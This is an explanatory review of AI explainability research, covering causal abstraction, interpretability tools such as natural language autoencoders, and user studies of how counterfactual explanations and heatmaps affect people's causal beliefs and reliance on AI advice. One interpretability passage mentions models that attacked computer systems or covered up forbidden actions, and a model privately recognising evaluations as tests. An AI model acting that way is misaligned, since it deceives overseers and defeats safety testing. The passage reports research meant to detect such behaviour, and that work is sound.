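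Even linear maps can mislead. Suppose one layer stores a, b and c, and the next adds all three at once. An analyst can use a linear map to re-describe the stored numbers as a + b, b and c. If the analyst sets a + b to 10 in the base run and keeps b = 2 and c = 3, a becomes 8 and the network outputs 8 + 2 + 3 = 13, as predicted. The test succeeds although the network never calculates a + b as a separate step. It correctly shows that the output depends on a and b only through their sum, but it doesn't show the order of the calculation.

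Another reply draws on *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), in which Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard connect what a system computes with generalisation. On this view, a proposed algorithm should predict cases that were not used to fit the map. A codebook that only stores its examples would fail this test, but a very flexible map might capture enough regularities to pass it.

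The experiment with random weights also suggests a control, which is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map is just as accurate there, its accuracy is not evidence about what the trained network learned. The objection is much weaker if the analyst names a specific state in advance and swaps it without fitting a map, because no fitted map could then be performing the computation instead of the network.

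Even a sound result may apply only to the wording the analyst tested. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They grouped the answers once by meaning and once by which internal features had contributed to them. The groupings often differed, since answers with the same meaning could come from different internal computations, and similar computations could produce answers with different meanings. Because their measure of contribution is approximate, they also changed the features directly and found evidence that this shifted the model towards the corresponding group of answers.

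### Complete accounts and translations into text

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now mainly pursues work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while investigators need answers about particular incidents, such as why a model attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had similarly moved away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "ambitious reverse-engineering".

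Some researchers are more optimistic about complete accounts. One reason for pessimism was that single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In the early image model InceptionV1, one neuron responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the AI company Goodfire, attributes much of this mixing to flaws in that model's design. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret. The essay's working hypothesis is that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are also easy to interpret. Even if this is right, describing every neuron would not by itself explain a particular answer, because researchers would still have to find out which neurons affected it.

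A less ambitious approach is to translate internal states into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first turns an internal state into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state.

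Anthropic used the method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some descriptions indicated that the model's internal states represented a conversation as a test, although its written output didn't mention this. This matters for safety testing because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass them. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and those given the translations did better than those using other methods.

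The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, so two copies of a model could in principle learn to use phrases that help with reconstruction but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods, including changing the prompt.

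Causal claims require such checks. "This looks like a test" may accurately describe an internal state that has no influence on the answer. To find out whether the state matters, an analyst has to remove the signs of a test from the prompt, or alter the state itself, and see whether the model behaves differently. The same applies to the Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, which lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

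Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal states directly, because the model's written reasoning may become less informative.

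## Testing what an explanation leads people to believe about causes

An applicant who reads "With an average credit limit, the lender would have approved this loan" may wrongly conclude that a higher limit makes people better able to repay. Checks on the model can't detect this mistake. Researchers have to show the explanation to people and ask them questions, but they seldom do. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any tests with users.

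### Advice for a friend who wants a higher salary

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether such explanations change what people believe about causes. In their first experiment, 93 people imagined a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary and asked for advice. They considered nine features, most of which fall into three kinds:

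- **Probable causes of a higher salary:** an advanced degree, and working in the private or public sector.
- **Probably irrelevant:** owning an office plant or a smart watch.
- **Probable effects of a higher salary:** expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse.

Hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips completed the list. Tešić and Hahn randomly divided the participants into three groups:

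| Group | What its members read |
|---|---|
| Control (30 people) | Various factors are related to salary; no mention of AI |
| Prediction (31) | An AI system uses these features, and it predicts that Tom earns less than £30,000 |
| Explanation (32) | The same prediction, with a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant |

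For each feature, participants answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect people with the feature to have a higher salary (expectation), how sure they were of that answer (confidence), and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature in the hope of earning more (action). The action question sometimes included a reminder to assume that Tom had the time and money.

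In Pearl's terms, the expectation question is about association and the action question is about intervention. They need separate answers. For example, someone who rents a penthouse probably earns a lot, but Tom won't get a pay rise by renting one.

The explanations raised the action ratings but had no clear effect on expectations:

| Comparison | Expectation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction groups | Different (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.74) |
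| Prediction and explanation groups | No clear difference (p = 0.36) | Higher with an explanation (p < 0.001) |

Participants learned from the explanations that each feature could change the AI system's prediction by itself. If this had only convinced them that office plants are a good sign of a high salary, their expectation ratings should have risen too. Tešić and Hahn therefore conclude that the explanations affected beliefs about causes. Some participants may instead have read advice into a sentence about what would have happened if Tom had owned a plant, and repeated that advice.

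The effect varied between features. The three groups' action ratings differed for seven of the nine features taken together (p < 0.001), but did not clearly differ for the degree and the sector (p = 0.12), probably because people already thought that these two affect salary.

Tešić and Hahn describe the overall effect on action ratings as relatively small (η² = 0.03), which means the groups account for about 3% of the variation. An effect of this size can still matter in practice, because much of the remaining variation comes from the features themselves, as almost anyone would recommend a degree more strongly than a plant.

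The figure also casts some doubt on the p-values. For the test they used, the usual formula is

η² = (H − k + 1)/(n − k)

where H is the test statistic (27 in this case), k is the number of groups and n is the number of observations. With n = 93 people, the result would be 0.28. It is 0.03 only if n = 837, which is nine ratings from each person. The test therefore seems to have treated every rating as independent, although ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The true uncertainty is then larger than the p-values suggest. Tešić and Hahn had first tried a model that allows for differences between people, but abandoned it because the ratings were too skewed.

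### A note that AI systems learn correlations

The second experiment had 271 participants and used the same materials, but half of the people in each condition also read a warning. The explanation group's warning was that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with salary does not necessarily cause it, and that the system's explanations also describe correlations. The warning appeared on its own page, with a reminder before the questions.

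The groups without the note repeated the first experiment. Action ratings were again higher with an explanation than with a prediction alone (p = 0.02), and expectation ratings again showed no clear difference (p = 0.31). But this time the prediction alone also raised action ratings above those of the control group. Just hearing that an AI system uses office plants to predict salaries seems to have made some people more willing to recommend a plant.

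The note lowered the action ratings of people who saw explanations (p = 0.01). Their ratings were then about the same as those of people who saw only the prediction, but still higher than in the control groups. The note made no clear difference to the ratings of people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.39), so it offset the effect of the explanations but not the effect of learning about the AI system.

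With the note, action ratings fell for almost every feature. Ideally, a warning would make people doubt the office plant without making them doubt the degree. If it makes them equally sceptical about everything, they are less likely to act on a false cause but no better at recognising a real one.

The experiments also have narrower limits:

- The participants were members of the public in the UK and Ireland, most of them women, and they answered online.
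- Salary is a familiar subject. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar ones, where people have weaker beliefs of their own.
- Each explanation mentioned one feature. Explanations that combine several might affect causal beliefs less, but they would take longer to read and might be less satisfying.
- The researchers relied on common sense to decide which features are causes. Expensive clothes might help someone at a job interview.
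- Willingness to recommend an action is an imperfect measure of causal belief. A person might recommend an office plant because it can do no harm.

### Predicting the app's decisions

Unlike Tešić and Hahn, Warren and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people understand the AI system. Their study used 127 people and a simulated app called SafeLimit. The app judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on their weight, sex, how much they had drunk, how long they had been drinking and whether their stomach was full.

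Participants first went through 40 cases. For each one they guessed the app's decision, and then saw the correct answer with one of three kinds of text:

- Counterfactual: John would have been under the limit with one unit less, 3 rather than 4.
- Causal: John is over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- Outcome only: John is over the limit.

They then predicted the app's decisions in 40 new cases, without feedback or explanations. Afterwards they filled in questionnaires about their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app. The accuracy figures below cover both sets of cases.

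| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was more accurate than the outcome-only group (p = 0.003), though by less than five percentage points. It was not clearly more accurate than the causal group (p = 0.245), but it was considerably more satisfied and trusting. The outcome-only group, which read no explanation, gave slightly higher satisfaction scores than the causal group, which read a reason, although that difference may be due to chance. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor guide to how much people have learned.

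The type of feature mattered more than the type of explanation. Between the practice cases and the new ones, people got better at judging the effects of sex and a full stomach, which each have two possible values. They did not improve for weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. This is discouraging for the lender, whose score uses three quantities that can take any value. Two further experiments with the app, with 136 and 211 participants, confirmed that people find features with two possible values easier.

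*How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, the abstract of a talk at IPMU 2024, reports other experiments in which people's preferences and accuracy diverge. In one, 177 people used either the alcohol app or an app about chemical safety that followed the same rules under unfamiliar names. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the apps' decisions equally well with either. Their accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing.

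In a follow-up, 173 people imagined that the new cases described themselves and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Counterfactual explanations led to somewhat more accurate decisions overall than causal explanations, but causal explanations worked better when the outcome was unsafe. In both safe and unsafe cases, the more useful explanation was the one that mentioned the danger.

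The researchers then reversed all the apps' decisions and explanations, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. People who used the alcohol app predicted its decisions correctly only 42% of the time, probably because they relied on what they already knew about alcohol. So in a familiar field, a high score may reflect what people knew beforehand rather than what the explanation taught them.

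These results are also hard to apply to causal understanding. SafeLimit used a standard formula for estimating blood alcohol, so drinking less would lower both the app's estimate and the real level. The correct answers about the model and about the world were therefore nearly the same. Someone could do well in the test without distinguishing the two, but understanding the lender's use of the credit limit requires that distinction.

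### Satisfaction among doctors and patients

Medical studies of explainable AI often ask users to judge the explanations they receive. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questionnaire items such as "I understood the explanations within the context of my work". A doctor can sincerely agree with that statement even after mistaking a risk score's reliance on low blood pressure for evidence of what sepsis has done to the patient.

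Preferences also differ between groups of users. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal explanations and mechanistic ones, which describe how something comes about. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. A hospital could use this result to decide which format to try first with patients, but the reported satisfaction does not show that patients understood their diagnosis better.

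The 33 physicians surveyed in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) preferred a written report combined with a box drawn around the suspicious area, and rated this combination best for understandability and completeness. Yet across the explanation methods, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

### A procedure for testing an explanation before use

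The salary experiments measured people's beliefs about the world, and the alcohol experiments measured how well people could predict a model's output. Anyone planning to give explanations to applicants, patients or staff can combine both measurements in six steps.

A test should recruit the explanation's intended readers and use its final wording. Results from the general public may not apply to loan officers. If a lender's letter will contain only one warning sentence, testing a full-page warning with reminders would overstate that sentence's effect.

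**2. A lender should randomly assign people to at least three groups.** The first sees only the prediction, the second also sees the explanation, and the third sees both with a warning note. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of the explanation. A fourth group that is told nothing about the model would show the effect of the prediction by itself. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) made similar comparisons with property professionals, who estimated asking prices for real German flats with no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. They also gave participants an incentive to decide well, and a lender could do the same by paying for correct answers.

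**3. Choose changes whose effects are known.** The list should include features that predict the outcome without causing it. For the loan score, four changes cover every combination:

| Change | Does the lender's score rise today? | Does the person become better able to repay? |
|---|---|---|
| A relative gives the applicant savings | Yes | Yes |
| The other bank raises the credit limit as a favour | Yes | No |
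| The applicant's rent falls | No | Yes |
| A clerk corrects the shoe size on the form | No | No |

People who treat the score as a description of the world will be wrong about the credit limit and the rent. In practice, the tester may know that a feature is not a cause because it was recorded after the outcome, or because an experiment found no effect. If neither kind of evidence is available, the tester can train a model on artificial data, such as data from the simulated subscription business in which reported bugs predicted renewals without affecting them.

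**4. Questions about the model and the world should be separate and use new cases.** To test understanding of the model, researchers might describe an applicant with an average income, savings one unit below average and a credit limit two units below, then ask participants to predict the decision. The score is −1.5, so the correct prediction is a refusal. To test beliefs about the world, they might ask how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that a higher limit would make this person better able to repay. They should ask separately whether participants would recommend seeking a higher limit, because an applicant may sensibly do so just to get the loan.

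**5. Record satisfaction, but don't count it towards a pass.** It can help in choosing between two explanations that have both passed.

**6. Researchers should set the pass marks before collecting data, and analyse one score per person.** Treating each person's answers as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

For the questions about the world, a useful score is the gap between a person's average rating for real causes and their average rating for features that are not causes. These invented figures show why the tester needs both averages as well as the gap:

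| Group | Real causes | Non-causes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Prediction and explanation | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Prediction, explanation and note | 55 | 20 | 35 |

The explanation has made people believe in false causes. The note brings those beliefs back to their original level, so it looks successful if the tester asks only about non-causes. But the note has also made people doubt the real causes, so they are no better at telling real causes from false ones than they were without the note.

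Finding no significant rise in false beliefs is not enough for a pass, because a small study would often miss one. The tester should choose the largest acceptable rise, say 5 points, and require a confidence interval that excludes anything larger. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = 2σ²(1.645 + 0.84)²/δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the largest acceptable rise. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of passing an explanation whose true effect is right at the limit and an 80% chance of passing one that has no effect. With σ = 25 and δ = 5, the answer is about 310 people per group, compared with 30 to 46 in the salary experiments.

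The possible results then lead to different decisions:

| Result, compared with the prediction alone | Decision |
|---|---|
| Better predictions in new cases, and false causal beliefs within the limit | Success: use the explanation to describe the model |
| The same, and a wider gap between real causes and non-causes | Success for questions about the world as well |
| Better predictions in new cases, but more belief in false causes | Failure as it stands: add a note and test again |
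| More satisfaction, but no better predictions | Failure: people only feel that they understand |
| With a note, less belief in false causes and unchanged belief in real ones | The note works |
| With a note, less belief in both | The note has only made people more doubtful: rewrite it |

Researchers need to test separately whether people reject the model's advice when it is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that explanations can change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without helping them recognise errors.

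If a general warning fails, a more specific one may work better. For example, the lender could write, "A higher credit limit would not by itself make you better able to repay." This corrects the most likely mistake without giving the applicant a reason to doubt that income and savings matter. The lender should test the new wording on people who have not seen the earlier versions.

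## Using explanations in decision support when the model is biased or wrong

Doctors, loan officers and other professionals often see a model's advice and then make the final decision themselves. They have to notice when the advice is wrong, and regulators hope that explanations will help. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has called on developers to let clinicians review the logic of medical AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An explanation can protect people only if it reveals the fault and the user acts on it. Researchers call it overreliance when users follow a model's wrong advice.

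Suppose a loan applicant's income and savings are each one unit below average, but another bank has raised their credit limit to one unit above average as a favour. The score is 0.5 × (−1 − 1 + 1) = −0.5, so the model recommends approval, although the applicant's expected repayment capacity is only −2. The marginal Shapley values are −0.5 for income, −0.5 for savings and +0.5 for the credit limit. A loan officer who knows that a credit limit is only a sign of repayment capacity will wonder why it is so high for someone with this income, and may find out why, but a colleague who takes the +0.5 as a good reason to lend will approve the loan.

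### Faults that nobody suspects

Models can learn shortcuts that have nothing to do with the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Early demonstrations suggested that explanations could expose such shortcuts. For instance, the developers of LIME used it to show that an image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But this doesn't show whether someone who had never thought of snow would have found the problem.

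Adebayo and colleagues tested this by building faults into models. One model estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and they added a hospital's tag to the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images changed its prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

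They then applied several kinds of explanation, including TCAV and heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution. The results depended on what the tester already knew:

- **A visible fault that the tester suspects.** Heatmaps highlighted the tag when the tester chose an image that contained it. TCAV detected the tag when the tester included it in the list of concepts.
- **A fault that the tester doesn't suspect.** On ordinary images without the tag, neither method clearly showed that anything was wrong.
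- **A fault that is hard to see.** Both methods struggled to detect reliance on background blur, even when the tester was looking for it.
- **No fault.** Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model uses it.

In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings:

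| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, after a warning about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV were more hesitant about the faulty model than about the sound one, but they didn't reject it. Only the group that had both a warning and TCAV rejected it.

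*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied later that year that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations after all, and proposed a way to compare all types of explanation methods. The two positions can be reconciled. A developer who can train both a sound model and a faulty one may find measurable differences between their explanations, but a hospital that has bought one model has nothing to compare its heatmaps with.

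More recent work suggests that written explanations can contain clues to an error that people overlook. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that the features of an explanation that predict whether the AI is correct differ from the ones that make people trust it. A language model's stated reasons may also leave out what influenced its answer. A supplier can manipulate attributions to conceal a model's bias, so its reassuring explanation is weak evidence that the model is fair.

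### Heatmaps that showed a bias

Even if an explanation reveals a model's fault, the user may not act on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician assessed patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

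The clinicians first assessed two cases without AI. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. For the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant features of the chest X-ray, such as low bone density in older patients.

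| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (68.3% to 77.8%) | – |
| Standard model, prediction only | about 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, prediction and heatmap | about 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | about 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | about 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

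Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. The loss in diagnostic accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This is no good evidence that the heatmaps helped, although they could have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. They clearly did not recover all of it, possibly because a clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out that the model may be responding to age.

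Other medical studies have mostly measured average accuracy, with mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, but that explanations added no significant improvement. However, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), a later eye-tracking study, reports a benefit from explanations that use dermatologists' own terms, and *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI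 collaboration* reports a benefit from explanations in an experiment with radiologists looking for lung lesions.

An average like this can hide harm. If the model is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average accuracy, even if they become worse at catching its mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case because its participants received only correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. To detect overreliance, researchers have to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately.

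### Written explanations for medical students

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, each chose between five drugs in 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The advice came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which was right 73.4% of the time. Without help, the students averaged 61.7% on similar questions.

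For every case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the AI's advice, and then divided the points again. A random half of the students saw an explanation with the advice. Payment depended on a scoring rule that made it most profitable to state honest probabilities. Accuracy here means the final probability a student gave to the correct drug.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
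|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Advice and explanation | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| Effect of the explanation, in points (95% interval) | +6.3 (4.9 to 7.7) | −4.9 (−8.0 to −1.8) |

These averages combine two situations in which explanations had opposite effects. Explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, but lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3% when the student was right and the AI was wrong. In the second situation, even advice without an explanation did a lot of harm, since students who had started with the right drug ended up giving it only about a third of the probability.

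The changes in probability also reveal how far the students trusted the AI. Suppose a student gives a drug 30%, and the AI then recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four drugs, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) ≈ 82%

A student who goes up to 85% instead is treating the AI as if it were right about 77% of the time. Khanna and colleagues calculated this implied accuracy for every decision. Without explanations, the students behaved on average as if the AI were 84% accurate when it was right and 76% accurate when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures rose to 88% and 79%, so explanations increased an existing overreliance. They also made students more certain of their answers, including when the AI was wrong.

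Khanna and colleagues attribute this to fluent writing. In their model, a language model's explanations are equally persuasive whether its advice is right or wrong, but readers take a persuasive explanation as a sign that the advice is right. The results fit this account, although their model assumes that the explanations are equally persuasive.

### The accuracy at which explanations start to do harm

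With these figures, anyone can calculate how accurate an AI has to be for explanations to help on average. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right. The average effect of adding explanations is

6.3a − 4.9(1 − a)

If the AI is right in 73% of cases (a = 0.73), this is a gain of 3.3 points. The gain is zero at a = 4.9/(6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44, so explanations do net harm if the AI is right in less than about 44% of cases.

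This threshold depends on several assumptions:

- **The two effects stay the same when the AI's accuracy changes.** In practice, people who often catch an AI making mistakes would probably trust its explanations less.
- **A point of accuracy is worth the same in every case.** If a point lost to wrong advice costs twice as much as a point gained from right advice, the threshold rises to 9.8/(6.3 + 9.8), or 61%.
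- **The estimates are exact.** Using the most and least favourable ends of both intervals gives thresholds of 19% and 62%.
- **The users are similar.** For students whose first choice was right, explanations added only 0.6 points when the AI was right and cost 14.4 when it was wrong, which gives a threshold of 96%. For students whose first choice was wrong, the threshold is about 9%.

The 44% threshold applies to the model's accuracy for the kind of patient being treated. Few hospitals would buy a model that was wrong more often than right overall, but a model that was right for 90% of all patients could be right for only 40% of those over 80. By this calculation, explanations would help on average but do harm among patients over 80, the group where the model is biased.

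### Laypeople and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with different levels of expertise. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public each judged 12 photographs of skin as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12.

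The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays. The simplest showed the AI's prediction and its confidence. Each of the others added a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with people's judgement without AI.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
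|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people more likely to agree with the AI. The prediction itself accounted for most of the gain of about 13 points and the loss of about 21 that news reports have concentrated on. The written explanation added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss. With those figures, adding the explanation does net harm if the AI is right less than about 58% of the time.

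The written explanations applied vague criteria to ambiguous features more often than they described features that were not in the image, which they rarely did. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and its explanation was that one half did not match the other. A person without medical training can see that the mole is uneven but can't judge whether it is uneven enough to matter.

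In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in each photograph without a list of options. On their own, they put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. The prediction alone helped most and written explanations helped least, although this difference was not statistically significant. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion.

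This is plausible, but the experiment may exaggerate the physicians' resistance. Their accuracy was only 11.5%, so wrong advice could hardly lower it. The clinicians in Jabbour's study started at 73%, and their accuracy fell about 11 points when they used a biased model. Xu and colleagues addressed the difficulty of the task by also giving it to 320 medical students, and found that more of the students deferred to the AI. However, they classed anyone who was wrong in every case where the AI was wrong as deferential. Someone who ignored the AI but knew little dermatology would also meet that definition, so the measure partly reflects skill.

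*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, adds that physicians were more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion, especially if it came with a written explanation. In the 2025 version of the paper, that combination raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 points. Each of the eight groups had about 19 physicians, so the difference is three or four people.

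### Explanations that people can check

In one recent experiment, explanations helped people follow right advice and correct wrong advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right about six of them. ChatGPT-5 generated the predictions and explanations, but one group saw explanations written by human experts instead.

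| Support | Agreed with right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group with AI explanations beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but its members still failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice. The result for overall accuracy is clear, but the result for corrections is less certain because the paper reports identical test statistics for both measures, which suggests a copying error.

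The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. Among 100 students, accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no type of explanation was clearly better than the prediction alone. People corrected 16.2% of the wrong advice when they saw written explanations and 37.5% when they saw the AI's probabilities, but the difference across the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

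In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's prediction, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the prediction, and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not.

Comparing the studies fairly requires separating the explanation's effect from the prediction's, so the next table shows how many percentage points the explanation added. The columns stand for the standard and biased models in Jabbour's study, and for agreeing with right advice and correcting wrong advice in the logic questions.

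| Study | Users | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Heatmap | +1.5 | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | Laypeople | Heatmap | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Laypeople | Text | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Text | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Cohen and colleagues | University students, logic questions | Text | +26.7 | +20.0 |

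Heatmaps neither helped nor hurt much, while text had larger effects. Whether the text helped against wrong advice may depend on whether the reader could check it. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the passage. A layperson can't do this with a claim about moles. For the visual puzzles, people have to translate the words back into shapes before they can check them. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar account but note that their experiments can't isolate the cause, because the tasks also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations.

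Expertise matters partly because it lets people check more, but it doesn't always protect them. In Khanna and colleagues' study, explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to students with above-average skill and below-average confidence, whose accuracy fell from 22.4% to 10.0%. These students had more correct answers to lose than weaker students, and were less sure of them than other strong students.

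For the lender, this suggests that explanations should include facts a loan officer can verify. An officer who reads "The credit limit added 0.5 to the score, and the other bank raised it last month" has a reason to call that bank, unlike one who reads "The applicant's overall financial profile is sound." Testers can also check whether users read the explanations at all by giving some users scrambled reasons, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did in ten cases about insulin doses.

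### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Columbia DBMI and Zewe recommend that users form their own opinion before they see the AI's. This takes little effort, and recording the first answer makes it possible to get a second opinion whenever the AI changes someone's mind.

There is only weak evidence that having people judge before they see the AI's advice prevents errors. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the order and found no significant difference in final accuracy for laypeople (p = 0.650) or physicians (p = 0.572). The share of laypeople who deferred to the AI was 8.4 points higher when its advice came first, but this difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between people. Khanna and colleagues had every student judge first, and explanations of wrong advice still lowered accuracy by 14.4 points among students who had initially been right.

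Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may help mainly by giving people enough confidence to resist that answer. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 students, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. Resisting the AI is useful only if their confidence is justified.

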